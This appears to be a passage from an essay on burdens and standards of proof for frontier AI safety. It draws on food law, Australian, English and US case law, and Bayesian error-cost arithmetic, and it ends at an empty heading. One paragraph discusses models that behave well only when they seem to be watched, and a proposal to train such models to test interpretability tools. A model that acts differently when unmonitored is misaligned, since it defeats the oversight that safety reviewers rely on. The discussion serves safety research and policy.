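Opponents of reversing the burden of proof object that nobody can prove a negative. This is a good argument against a zero-risk rule like the Delaney Clause, but a weaker one against a rule that sets a risk limit. US nuclear regulators, for example, expect a reactor designer to show that core damage would happen less than once in 10,000 years. AI developers have a harder problem because they may not yet have methods that could support such a claim about a catastrophe. In that case, a demanding standard would block safe systems as well as dangerous ones. Supporters of a reversed burden may accept this for the worst harms.

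Proof is also expensive, which favours large companies. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, wants AI companies to convince a regulator before release, as drug companies must. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, reports him as saying that winning FDA approval costs about a billion dollars. Most AI start-ups could not pay that, though the biggest companies could. The problem is smaller if the duty covers only frontier systems, whose developers already need a lot of money.

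Delay can harm people whether the maker or the regulator must provide the proof. The American Council on Science and Health (2012), an advocacy group, calls the Delaney Clause "hazardous to Americans' health" because it could reduce the supply of foods that may help prevent cancer. Patients may die waiting for a drug whose maker is still gathering evidence, and workers may fall ill while a regulator gathers evidence against a chemical.

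Which delay is worse depends on the harm from a mistaken approval, $H$, and the benefit of going ahead, $B$. That favours reversing the burden of proof for systems that might cause a catastrophe and leaving it with the authority for most other software. The law would then need a trigger that is easy to check, such as tonnage in REACH. Otherwise the parties would have to argue about whether a system was dangerous before deciding who bears the burden.

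### Affirmative safety for AI

In *Taking control*, an early AI proposal, Miotti and Wasil (2023) wanted governments to prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computation unless the developer provided affirmative evidence of safety. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in more detail in *Affirmative safety*. A regulator names the categories of risk and sets a limit for each, and a developer must show that its activities stay below every limit, not just that there is no clear evidence of danger.

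Wasil and colleagues give purely illustrative risk limits of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for a large increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They do not say whether 1 in 100,000 applies per year, per model or per company, or how confident the regulator must be that a developer has kept within the limit. The proposal therefore assigns the burden of proof and sets stricter risk limits for graver harms, but it leaves the standard of proof undefined.

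A developer could offer evidence from the model's outputs, its internal workings and the way it was trained. Outputs alone may mislead, since a model might behave well only when there are signs that it is being watched. Wasil and colleagues suggest a way to test the tools developers use to look inside models. Researchers would train some models to follow instructions and others to ignore them when they appear to be unmonitored. The developer would then have to use the tools to tell the two kinds apart on inputs where their outputs were identical. In 2024 they knew of no finding from inside a model that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. They also wanted evidence about the company, including its security against theft, its safety culture and its plans for emergencies.

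Later supporters have focused on making the idea workable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but adds that governments must build the capacity to check what developers submit. It also expects the approach to encourage phased releases. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that a government approval system deserves serious consideration and sets out groundwork that should come first.

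*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a single project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work, require its technical teams to present a safety case to its board before passing each of a series of thresholds. The paper says the project should follow this rule strictly, but also that a watertight case for a very advanced model may be impossible before the model has been trained. If both points are right, the project would at some stage have to stop or accept a weaker case than the rule requires.

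Developers have adopted some of the language. Anthropic once promised in its safety policy that, when its models could automate enough AI research, it would present an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to "acceptable levels". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the policy never defined an acceptable level. Anthropic had accepted the burden of proof but could still decide how much proof was enough.

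The US government briefly considered reversing the burden of proof in 2026. In May the economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that future models might go through a process in which they are "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). President Trump then postponed the order because he worried that it would weaken American companies' lead over China. The version he signed in June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports, and made the review voluntary, so a developer can skip it and still release its model.

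Some sceptics of regulation find parts of the idea reasonable but doubt that anyone could apply it fairly. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) generally prefers to rely on existing laws for each industry. Requiring companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build the next ones sounds practical to Lorica, who nevertheless asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

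A bill that Anthropic drafted in October 2026 would let the US Commerce Department ask a court to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, expects the bill's effect to depend less on those numbers than on its definitions, including what counts as "imminent" and who carries the burden of proof.

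## The Briginshaw principle and its rejection in England

Courts have already tried asking for stronger evidence in more serious cases. Australian courts still do so under the Briginshaw principle, named after a 1938 divorce case. English judges developed a "heightened" civil standard from the 1950s and abandoned it in 2008, largely because it rested on a confusion between how bad an event would be and how likely it was.

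### The Briginshaws' divorce

Frederick Briginshaw asked a court in Victoria for a divorce on the ground that his wife, Clarice, had committed adultery. According to the judgment of the High Court of Australia, the couple separated in 1935 and she moved to Tasmania in 1937. That June she met a 21-year-old bank clerk at a dance. Both said that he drove her back to her hotel, talked to her in the car for about twenty minutes and kissed her twice. To prove that more had happened, the husband relied on the pair's alleged confessions, mostly to a private investigator and a young woman who had volunteered to collect evidence. Both denied adultery in court.

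The trial judge, Justice Martin, said he did not know what to believe. He added that in an ordinary civil case he "might well consider" that the probabilities favoured the husband. But he was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, so he refused the divorce. The husband appealed, arguing that Martin had required too much proof.

Under Victoria's Marriage Act, a court had to "satisfy itself, so far as it reasonably can" about the alleged facts. The High Court held that this did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. It still dismissed the appeal, because most of the judges thought Martin had never been persuaded that the adultery took place. Only Chief Justice Latham would have ordered a new trial.

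Later courts have mostly quoted Justice Dixon. In his view, a party to a civil case has to prove its facts to the "reasonable satisfaction" of the court, and whether a judge should be satisfied depends partly on the seriousness of the allegation, how unlikely the event is in itself, and the gravity of the consequences of a finding. If the only question is on which of two dates something happened, a judge can settle it on fairly loose evidence. But Dixon ruled out "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences" as the basis for finding that someone had done something gravely wrong.

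### Why the principle is not a third standard

Dixon said that he was not adding a standard between the civil and criminal ones. He thought that when judges say a party must prove fraud "clearly", they are describing the care a court needs to take before it is satisfied. The required probability would stay just above 50% for both the disputed date and the fraud, but the kind of evidence that could persuade a sensible judge it had been reached would differ.

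His colleagues did not all describe the standard that way. Latham wrote that the standard itself would "naturally vary" with the importance of the issue. Justice McTiernan thought it contrary to settled principle to find adultery merely because it was more likely than not, and Justice Starke came close to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. Dixon himself added that a judge must feel "an actual persuasion" and cannot simply compare probabilities. If that requires a probability higher than just over 50%, the principle looks a lot like a sliding standard.

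On a more sympathetic reading, the gravity of an allegation calls for fuller evidence, not a higher probability. A judge might think a claim 60% likely after hearing one vague witness, or after weeks of detailed testimony. The vague witness may be enough for a dispute over a date, but a judge deciding whether someone committed fraud could reasonably want to hear more. The same idea makes sense for AI. A reviewer might be 95% sure that a model is safe after a few short tests, or after a year of determined attacks on it, but one more test is much more likely to change the reviewer's mind in the first case. Waiting for another test is therefore more worthwhile in that case, especially if the possible harm is large.

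Australia's Parliament put a version of the principle into the Evidence Act 1995. Section 140 keeps the balance of probabilities as the civil standard, and subsection 140(2) requires courts to consider the nature of the claim or defence, the nature of the subject matter and "the gravity of the matters alleged". The consequences of a finding are not among the listed factors, but courts may consider others.

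By then the High Court had changed its explanation of why serious allegations need strong evidence. In *Neat Holdings v Karajan Holdings* (1992), it said that calls for clear proof of fraud reflect a "conventional perception" that people do not ordinarily commit fraud. This explanation rests on how often fraud happens, so it would apply even if a finding of fraud had no consequences.

In practice, people have found it hard to distinguish the principle from a third standard of proof. The legal scholar Loretta de Plevitz argued in 2003 that Australian tribunals had misread it as such a standard in discrimination cases, making it harder for victims to prove their complaints.

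### England's heightened civil standard

The English version of the principle began with *Bater v Bater* (1951), also a divorce case. Lord Justice Denning said that fraud, and some allegations in divorce cases, needed a higher "degree of probability" than ordinary civil claims, though not as high as in a criminal court. He said the degree should be commensurate with the occasion. Lord Hoffmann criticised the decision in a speech reproduced by the blog Stop Injustice Now (2008). He said the court had ruled that a judge would be wrong to apply the criminal standard to allegations of cruelty, but right to require proof of them beyond reasonable doubt, which is the same standard.

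Six years later, in *Hornal v Neuberger Products* (1957), Lord Justice Morris treated the gravity of an allegation as one of the circumstances a court weighs when deciding what probably happened, which is compatible with a single standard. But according to the House of Lords' *In re CD (Original Respondent and Cross-appellant) (Northern Ireland)* (2008), later judges kept repeating Denning's phrase, and some may have concluded that certain civil cases required a higher standard.

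In *Re H* (1996), a case about when courts may take children into care, Lord Nicholls tried to explain the practice without a higher standard of proof. He said that the more serious an allegation is, the less likely it is to be true, so a court needs stronger evidence before finding it more likely true than not. Fraud is usually less likely than negligence, and deliberate injury less likely than an accident. The appeal of this approach seems to have been that it could accommodate an "instinctive feeling" that courts should be surer before they find serious allegations proved, as Lord Nicholls put it in a passage quoted in *Evidence allowed*, a summary of the case. He justified this instinct with a claim about probability, although the instinct concerns how bad a mistake would be.

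The heightened standard came closest to the criminal one in *McCann* (2002), which the UK Supreme Court's *Jones v Birmingham City Council and another* (2023) describes. The police had obtained anti-social behaviour orders banning three brothers from part of Manchester. These were civil orders, but breaking one was a crime. When the brothers appealed, the Crown Court judge found it "difficult to establish reliable gradations" between a heightened civil standard and the criminal one, so he decided that he and the magistrates sitting with him had to be sure. Lord Bingham, then Lord Chief Justice, had already said that the two standards were indistinguishable for all practical purposes.

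The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, told magistrates to apply the criminal standard in every case involving these orders, even though the standard of proof was meant to adjust to the occasion. Lord Steyn justified this on the pragmatic ground that it made the magistrates' task simpler.

### The return to a single standard

The Lords dropped the heightened standard in *Re B* (2008), another case about children who might be at risk. Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) quotes Baroness Hale saying "loud and clear" that courts should settle such facts on the ordinary balance of probabilities, "neither more nor less". In her view, neither a grave allegation nor grave consequences raise that standard. She also rejected Lord Nicholls's assumption that more serious allegations are less likely to be true. The extracts in *In re B (Children)*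 include her statement that there is "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability".

In the same case, Lord Hoffmann explained how the confusion had arisen. Some courts had applied the criminal standard, or something like it, to civil proceedings with grave consequences. Others had meant only that it takes strong evidence to show that an improbable event probably happened. And some judges had confused the standard of proof with the likelihood of the event.

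*CD*, which a different panel of Lords decided on the same day, shows why grave events are not always improbable. A convicted murderer released on licence went back to prison after two young nieces said he had sexually abused them. The commissioners who reviewed his detention found that he probably had. Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal thought they should have looked for more cogent evidence, because it is abnormal for someone to abuse a child in the family. The Lords disagreed because the evidence left no doubt that someone had abused the girls, and given that, it was not inherently unlikely that the abuser was a relative.

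The legal blog Head of Legal (2008) reports that Hale made a similar point about murder. The blog adds that demanding more proof of allegations because they seem incredible is dangerous, particularly in cases of child abuse.

The judges in *CD* still saw a link between consequences and likelihood. Lord Carswell gave the example of a bank manager accused of stealing a small sum. The theft could end the manager's career, which makes the manager less likely to risk it. Lord Brown accepted this, but said a tribunal that thought the manager probably guilty would be quite wrong to find otherwise just to spare the manager the consequences. In *Jones*, the UK Supreme Court went further than Lord Carswell and ruled out any general requirement for more cogent evidence when an allegation or its consequences are serious.

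Canada's Supreme Court reached much the same position in *F.H. v McDougall* (2008), in which a former pupil of a residential school accused a supervisor of sexual assault. The court held that civil cases have one standard of proof, the balance of probabilities. Justice Rothstein also objected to the idea that judges should examine the evidence more carefully in serious cases, because it implies that they may be less careful in others.

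In England the single standard then spread to inquests. James Maughan died in prison in 2016. The coroner decided that the jury could not be sure he had meant to kill himself, but the jury recorded that, on the balance of probabilities, he had. His brother argued that a finding of suicide needed proof beyond reasonable doubt. The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument by three votes to two in *R (on the application of Maughan) v Her Majesty’s Senior Coroner* (2020). The ruling lowered the standard for findings of unlawful killing as well as for suicide, as Dolan (2020) observed in *Probably unlawful killing*.

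One of Lady Arden's reasons was that coroners who needed criminal proof would probably record too few suicides, and inquests now exist partly to find lessons for the future. Lord Kerr, dissenting, saw nothing wrong with keeping suicide and unlawful killing in a special category. Lady Arden's argument applies well to AI incidents, because an investigator who recorded a model's role in an attack only when it was proved beyond reasonable doubt would miss many cases that developers could learn from.

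### The lion in Regent's Park

Lord Hoffmann had illustrated improbability in an earlier case, *Rehman* (2001), with an animal in Regent's Park, which contains London Zoo. Showing that the animal was probably a lioness takes more cogent evidence than showing that it was probably an Alsatian, although "probably" means the same in both cases. In *Re B* Hale added that an animal seen on grass where people walk their dogs is much more likely to be a dog, but one seen next to the lions' enclosure with the door open may well be a lion.

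Bayes' rule shows how much the setting matters. It says that

$$\text{odds after the evidence}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{chance of the evidence if it is a lion}}{\text{chance of the evidence if it is a dog}}.$$

Suppose a witness who reports a lion is the kind who correctly identifies lions 99% of the time and mistakes a dog for a lion once in 1,000 times. The report is therefore 990 times as likely if the animal is a lion than if it is a dog. If the odds of a lion on the grass were 1 to 100,000 before the report, they are 990 to 100,000 after it. That is a probability of about 1%, so a court would find that the animal was a dog. A second, independent witness would raise the probability to about 91%. Beside the open enclosure, where the odds might start at 1 to 1, one witness would raise it to 99.9%.

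The lion is equally dangerous in both places, and the civil standard is just above 50% in both. The court needs another witness for the sighting on the grass only because a lion is less likely to be there in the first place.

Suppose a park keeper must decide whether to keep the park open after one report of a lion on the grass. If leaving people in the park with a lion would be 1,000 times as bad as clearing it needlessly, the error-cost rule says the keeper should keep it open only if the animal is more than 99.9% likely to be a dog. The animal is only about 99% likely to be a dog, so the keeper should clear the park. The keeper and the court can agree about the probability and still act differently, because the consequences of their mistakes differ.

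In 2018 the Court of Appeal criticised a trial judge's use of this sort of arithmetic, and even suggested that talk of the probability of a past event was pseudo-mathematics. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) defend the arithmetic in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, though Mostyn is a judge and admits to being implicated in the dispute. They think Bayes' rule helps judges avoid contradicting themselves, though judges can find facts well without it. The Court of Appeal's objection matters less for AI, since a safety claim is mostly about what might happen in the future.

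### From the courts to AI

*McCann* is a warning against telling a reviewer to demand more evidence "in proportion to the severity of the harm" without specifying how much. Experienced judges could not find reliable steps between the civil and criminal standards, and there is no obvious reason an AI company's safety board would do better. Given the same instruction, one board could require 80% confidence and another 99.9%.

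But English law still demands more proof when more is at stake. It sets the standard by type of case, before anyone hears the evidence. A civil claim must be proved on the balance of probabilities and a criminal charge beyond reasonable doubt. Lord Brown said in *CD* that serious consequences are relevant to which standard applies in the first place. US courts have a third fixed standard between these two. The English judges rejected a continuous scale, and their reasons leave room for an AI regulator to set a definite standard for each class of hazard in advance.

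The lion example also shows that the standard of proof should depend on how bad a pandemic would be, while the chance of a model causing one should be estimated separately. Lord Nicholls's shortcut would be harmful here. A reviewer who assumed that catastrophes are unlikely because they are so serious would want stronger evidence that a model was dangerous, when the severity is a reason to want stronger evidence that it is safe. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends on its abilities and safeguards, not on how many people the pathogen would kill.

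Reviewers may still start from a low probability of disaster for a model much like earlier, harmless ones. But a low starting probability is harder to justify for a model with far greater biological skill, which is more like an animal standing beside the open enclosure.

Courts have another habit that safety reviewers should avoid. Lord Hoffmann described fact-finding as a system in which the only values are 0 and 1: a court treats a fact that is 51% likely as having happened, and one that is 49% likely as not having happened. *Re H* applied this to predictions, so that a court may foresee harm to a child only on the basis of facts that someone has proved. Lord Browne-Wilkinson dissented, using the example of officials in 1940 who receive five unconfirmed sightings of what may be enemy bombers. They cannot say that any one sighting was probably a bomber, but they would be foolish not to sound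 the alarm. If each sighting has a 20% chance of being real, and the sightings are independent, the chance that at least one is real is

$$1-0.8^5\approx 0.67.$$

A developer might have five worrying test results, each of which probably has an innocent explanation. If it treated each one as disproved, it would report no evidence of danger. Test results often share a cause, such as a faulty test, so the chance that at least one result reflects a real danger could be well below 67%, but it would not be zero.

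The biggest difference between the court cases and AI is whom the extra proof protects. In *Briginshaw* it protected a wife accused of adultery, and in *McCann* three brothers who might be banned from part of their city. For a frontier AI system, extra proof of safety would protect the people exposed to the harm. A regulator who copied the Briginshaw principle without noticing this could end up protecting the company instead, by requiring especially strong evidence of danger on the grounds that calling its model dangerous is a serious matter and would badly damage the company.

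Britain's gang injunctions are a closer model. After a 2008 ruling in effect required criminal proof for them, Parliament passed a law setting the standard at the balance of probabilities, to protect the public from gang violence. Jerome Jones, whose injunction kept him out of much of central Birmingham for two years, argued that the effects on his life were too serious for the civil standard. Seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously rejected his appeal, noting that Parliament had lowered the standard deliberately and had added safeguards, including a two-year limit and court review. A regulator could ask for a similar power to halt a release on less than criminal proof, for a limited time and subject to review. A company would usually have a weaker complaint than Jones did, since a delayed product is a smaller loss than being kept out of much of one's city centre.

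## Intermediate standards of proof in US due-process law

American courts choose among a few fixed standards of proof by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake. The US Constitution requires "due process", meaning a state must use fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. The Briginshaw principle lets a judge decide how much evidence a serious allegation needs, but the US Supreme Court sets a minimum standard for a whole class of cases.

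### Two mistakes and three factors

Justice Harlan used the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970) to explain how to choose a standard of proof. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge conceded that the evidence might not prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, but New York required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases. He sent the boy to a training school for 18 months, which could have been extended to six years. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and required the criminal standard.

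Harlan agreed. Courts can only form a belief about what probably happened, he wrote, so they will sometimes convict innocent people and sometimes acquit guilty ones. A higher standard of proof reduces wrongful convictions but increases wrongful acquittals, and the choice of standard should depend on how bad each mistake is for society. In a dispute over money, a wrong verdict for either side is about equally bad, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. Harlan thought it far worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. He cited the article in which Kaplan had worked out the juror's formula two years earlier, but gave no numbers himself.

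In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court listed three factors for deciding what due process requires:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedures will lead to a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Officials had stopped Eldridge's disability benefits without a hearing. The Court decided that he had no right to one before the benefits stopped, partly because he would receive the missed payments if he eventually won. The case was about hearings, but the Court later used the same factors to choose standards of proof.

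Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticises the test for concentrating on technique and neglecting value. It specifies which factors a judge should weigh but not how to compare them, for example how much a year of freedom matters relative to the cost of a hearing.

### Civil commitment in *Addington*

In December 1975, police arrested Frank Addington for threatening his mother, and she asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. Texas had already committed him temporarily seven times in about six years, and indefinitely three times. During a six-day trial, the state presented evidence of delusions, threats and assaults, and two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous. Addington accepted that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The judge told the jury to look for "clear, unequivocal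 and convincing evidence", and the jury found against him.

Addington argued that the state should have had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance was enough. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both positions 8–0 and required at least clear and convincing evidence.

The Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard because a person wrongly committed loses their freedom and may suffer lasting stigma. Texas had a legitimate interest in treating ill people and protecting the public, but no interest in confining anyone who was neither ill nor dangerous. Everyone behaves oddly at times, and under a low standard a jury might commit someone because of a few isolated incidents. The Court concluded that a person with much more to lose than the state should not bear an equal share of the risk of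 error.

Several of its reasons for not requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt also concerned the harm caused by mistakes. Commitment was not a punishment, and doctors and relatives would keep seeing the patient, so they could correct a mistaken commitment. Going without treatment was also bad for a seriously ill person, whereas a guilty defendant who goes free is usually better off. These reasons bring the harm of wrongly committing someone closer to the harm of wrongly failing to commit them, which justifies a lower standard.

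The Court's other main reason was that the evidence could rarely meet the criminal standard. A criminal jury decides whether someone committed a particular act, but a commitment jury has to rely on psychiatrists' interpretations. The Court thought the subtleties of diagnosis put certainty "virtually beyond reach in most situations". If states had to prove illness and likely danger beyond reasonable doubt, they might have to turn away many patients who badly needed care.

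This argument is weaker than it looks, because the error-cost rule sets the same standard however well psychiatrists can predict. If wrongly committing someone is three times as bad as wrongly releasing them, the standard is 75%. If psychiatrists predict poorly, they may rarely be able to justify more than 80% confidence, and a 90% standard would release many people whom the state should have committed. Poor evidence therefore makes an excessively high standard more harmful, but it doesn't justify going below 75%.

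About a dozen jurisdictions already required proof beyond reasonable doubt for commitment, which suggests that the standard was not always impossible to meet. The Court replied that their choice did not show that the standard would suit every state, but left states free to adopt it. *Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and legislatures.

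In *Addington*, the harms of the two possible errors were close enough to justify a middle standard even without the argument about the limits of the evidence. An AI developer could cite the case to argue that regulators should settle for 75% confidence that a frontier model is safe, since nobody can be 99.99% sure. But if wrongly approving a model would be thousands of times as bad as wrongly holding it back, the harms don't justify a middle standard, and the regulator has to decide whether it is willing to enforce a standard that nobody can meet.

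### Parental rights in *Santosky*

In 1978, Ulster County, New York, asked a court to permanently end John and Annie Santosky's parental rights to three young children it had taken from them in 1973 and 1974. New York law required only a preponderance of the evidence. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the state needed at least clear and convincing evidence.

The majority applied the three *Mathews* factors. The parents' interest was especially strong because they could lose their children permanently. A New York order ending parental rights was final once the appeals were over, whereas a hospital can discharge a patient it should never have admitted.

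The risk of error was high too. The law on neglect was vague, and the state had far more money and expertise than most parents. Its caseworkers had dealt with the family and then testified against the parents. The state could also try again if it lost, as Ulster County had done after failing in 1976.

A higher standard would burden the government little. Thirty-five states already had one, with no apparent effect on the speed or cost of their hearings. New York itself required clear and convincing evidence for traffic offences.

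The majority also said that courts must set the standard in advance, because both sides need to know from the start who bears the risk of error. As in *Addington*, it declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because a lack of affection between parent and child is hard to prove. Congress, however, had required that standard for Native American families in 1978.

Justice Rehnquist's dissent, which three other justices joined, pointed out that a higher standard reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Suppose a court hears 100 cases, in each of which the parents are 65% likely to be unfit. Under a preponderance standard, it ends parental rights in all 100 cases, about 35 of them wrongly. Under a 75% standard, it ends none and wrongly fails to free about 65 children for adoption. The higher standard produces more errors in total, so it is better only if wrongly ending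 parental rights is at least 1.9 times as bad as wrongly preserving them.

Rehnquist thought New York could reasonably treat a mistake in the parents' favour as being as bad as a mistake against them, since it might return a child to an abusive home or leave them moving between foster homes for years. The majority thought such a mistake usually just preserved an "uneasy status quo", since the child was already in care and a judge could keep them there. In effect, they disagreed about how harmful the default was, and people who disagree about delaying an AI system often disagree about this too.

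Rehnquist also wanted to judge the standard alongside New York's other safeguards, which had included more than seven hearings over four and a half years. The majority replied that hearings give a judge information, but only the standard of proof sets how sure the judge must be. By the same reasoning, a long testing programme may help an AI developer meet the standard but does not justify lowering it.

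### What the phrases mean in practice

In *Addington* the Court admitted that it had found no study comparing how jurors apply all three standards. It suspected that people understood the difference between the civil and criminal standards better than they understood the intermediate standard.

In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), federal trial judge Jack Weinstein published a survey of the ten judges in his district, the Eastern District of New York. He had to decide whether a convicted man belonged to the Gambino crime family and should therefore get a longer sentence. Eight judges put clear and convincing evidence between 60% and 75% probability. Nine put proof beyond reasonable doubt between 76% and 95%, so one judge's criminal standard was almost the same as another's standard for clear and convincing evidence. Another judge called the intermediate standards "elusive and unhelpful".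 Weinstein also asked about "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, which is meant to be slightly stricter than clear and convincing evidence, and one judge rated it higher than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

A larger survey, *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), asked 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, to choose percentages in steps of five. It also summarises the answers Simon and Mahan collected for *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971).

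| Who answered | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges (Simon and Mahan) | 61% | – | 89% |
| Jurors (Simon and Mahan) | 73% | – | 79% |
| Students (Simon and Mahan) | 73% | – | 89% |
| Ten judges (*Fatico*) | just over 50% | 60–75% | 76–95% |
| 124 judges (*Legal Standards By The Numbers*) | 54% | 73% | 90% |

The judges' averages for reasonable doubt have varied little. McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982) also reported an average of about 90%, from a survey of 195 federal judges. That figure implies that a wrongful conviction is about nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, close to the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

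Judges agreed less about the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence. In the 2016 survey, the standard deviation of their answers was 10.6 percentage points, so a fairly lenient judge might require a probability of 63% and a fairly strict one 84%. A 63% threshold implies that wrongly accepting a claim is 1.7 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, while an 84% threshold implies that it is more than five times as bad.

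Jurors are a bigger problem for an intermediate standard, because those in Simon and Mahan's study put the civil and criminal standards only six points apart, which leaves almost no room for a third between them. In a 1996 experiment by Horowitz and Kirkpatrick, 480 jury-eligible adults put the criminal standard at 61% on average. In the Second Circuit's *Vargas v. Keane* (1996), a judge described a small survey in which the averages ranged from 79.4% to 93.9%, depending on how the judge's instructions defined reasonable doubt. Some courts avoid defining the phrase. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite a ruling that Illinois trial judges should not try to define it for juries.

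Numbers seem to convey a standard of proof better than verbal definitions do. When Kagehiro and Stanton (1985) varied the verbal definition in mock trials, the students' verdicts did not change. When they instead gave the students figures such as 51%, 71% and 91%, the higher figures led to more acquittals. Similarly, the UN's climate panel uses "very likely" to mean more than 90%, but members of the public in one survey took it to mean 65% to 75%. The researchers found that people understood best when they saw the words and the numbers together. An AI regulator that required "clear and convincing evidence of safety" would do well to put a percentage beside the phrase.

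Weinstein estimated that the exact percentage assigned to the standard of proof affected no more than one criminal case in ten, because guilt was usually either obvious or very doubtful. It would probably matter more often for frontier AI, where reviewers may have to decide from partial tests and disputed arguments.

### Applying the method to an AI release

A regulator using the *Mathews* factors to choose a standard of proof for safety claims would have to treat the people exposed to the harm, rather than the developer, as the counterparts of the patient or the parent.

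An AI agent that edits customers' files might corrupt some of them. The customers could lose work, but the company could restore most files from backups and pay for the rest, much as the government could repay Eldridge. If releasing a faulty agent would still be three times as bad as holding back a sound one, the regulator should require a 75% probability that the agent is sound, which is roughly where judges put clear and convincing evidence. The regulator should also require a two-week trial on copies of real files, because it would be cheap and would probably find most of the faults. If customers could recover everything they lost, a preponderance of the evidence might be enough.

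A model might help someone start a pandemic, and nobody could reverse the deaths or compensate the victims. Suppose that, if the safety claim were false, releasing the model would carry a 1% chance of a pandemic a million times as bad as losing the benefit of the release. The expected loss would be 10,000 times the benefit, so the standard of proof should be about 99.99%, far above any the courts use. A regulator that borrowed the criminal standard, at 90%, would accept a 1 in 10 chance that the claim was false, about a thousand times what these losses justify.

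The risk of error is also high, for some of the reasons the majority gave in *Santosky*. The developer usually has more money and expertise than the reviewer, it creates much of the evidence, and it can try again after failing. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, five independent attempts give it a

$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.23$$

chance of passing at least once. A reviewer therefore needs to know about every attempt, including the failures. More testing is worth a lot here, because even a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic could outweigh months of delay.

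The comparison with courts is limited because most trials are about what one person has already done, while a release decision is a prediction about what a system and millions of users will do. Harlan was writing about disputes over "some earlier event". *Addington* is the closest of these cases because it involved predicting danger, but it is also the one in which the Court most doubted that anyone could be sure.

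Courts also make their mistakes across many separate cases. If judges commit 1,000 people who are each 75% likely to need commitment, they will wrongly commit about 250, and doctors can discharge many of them later. A developer that releases a model when it is 75% confident that it is safe takes a 1 in 4 chance of exposing everyone to the danger at once. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

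The Supreme Court designs procedures for "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That is sensible for parental-rights hearings, where the worst outcome is terrible but similar from one family to the next. But a few exceptional AI releases could account for most of the expected harm, so a standard set for the typical release would be far too low for those few.

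## Assigning severity classes to general-purpose AI hazards

Before a regulator can demand stronger evidence for worse hazards, someone has to sort the hazards by severity. A severity class groups hazards by the worst harm they could credibly cause. Engineers routinely assign these classes to products with a defined job, but their method is hard to apply to an AI model that will attempt almost anything its users ask.

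### Products with a defined function

A hospital infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. To rate its hazards, an engineer would:

1. List its functions, such as delivering the drug and sounding an alarm when air gets into the line.
2. List the ways each function can fail. The pump might run too fast, too slowly or not at all, and the alarm might stay silent or go off for no reason.
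3. Rate the worst credible effect of each failure in the place where nurses will use the pump. Too much morphine could stop a patient's breathing, which belongs in a high class. A false alarm wastes a nurse's time and belongs in a low one.

A morphine pump cannot deliver more than its bag holds, so the design limits the harm. In aviation and several other industries, a hazard's severity class determines how rigorous the engineer's evidence must be.

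Assigning severity classes to the hazards of a general-purpose model is difficult from the first step. The same model can draft letters, write software, plan laboratory work and operate a computer, and people use it in ways the developer never listed.

The second step assumes that harm comes from malfunction, as when a pump overdoses a patient. A list of malfunctions would leave out misuse, such as a model helping someone break into a power company, because the model is doing what its user wants.

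At the third step, a general-purpose model has no single operating setting. If it finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the result is a repair if the hospital's staff asked for the search, but could be a disaster if a criminal did. Nothing limits the harm as the morphine bag does, since a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Raters also have no record of AI catastrophes to help them decide which effects are credible, so one rater could trace a path from almost any skill to mass death while another dismissed every such path as far-fetched.

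### Thresholds, tiers and bands

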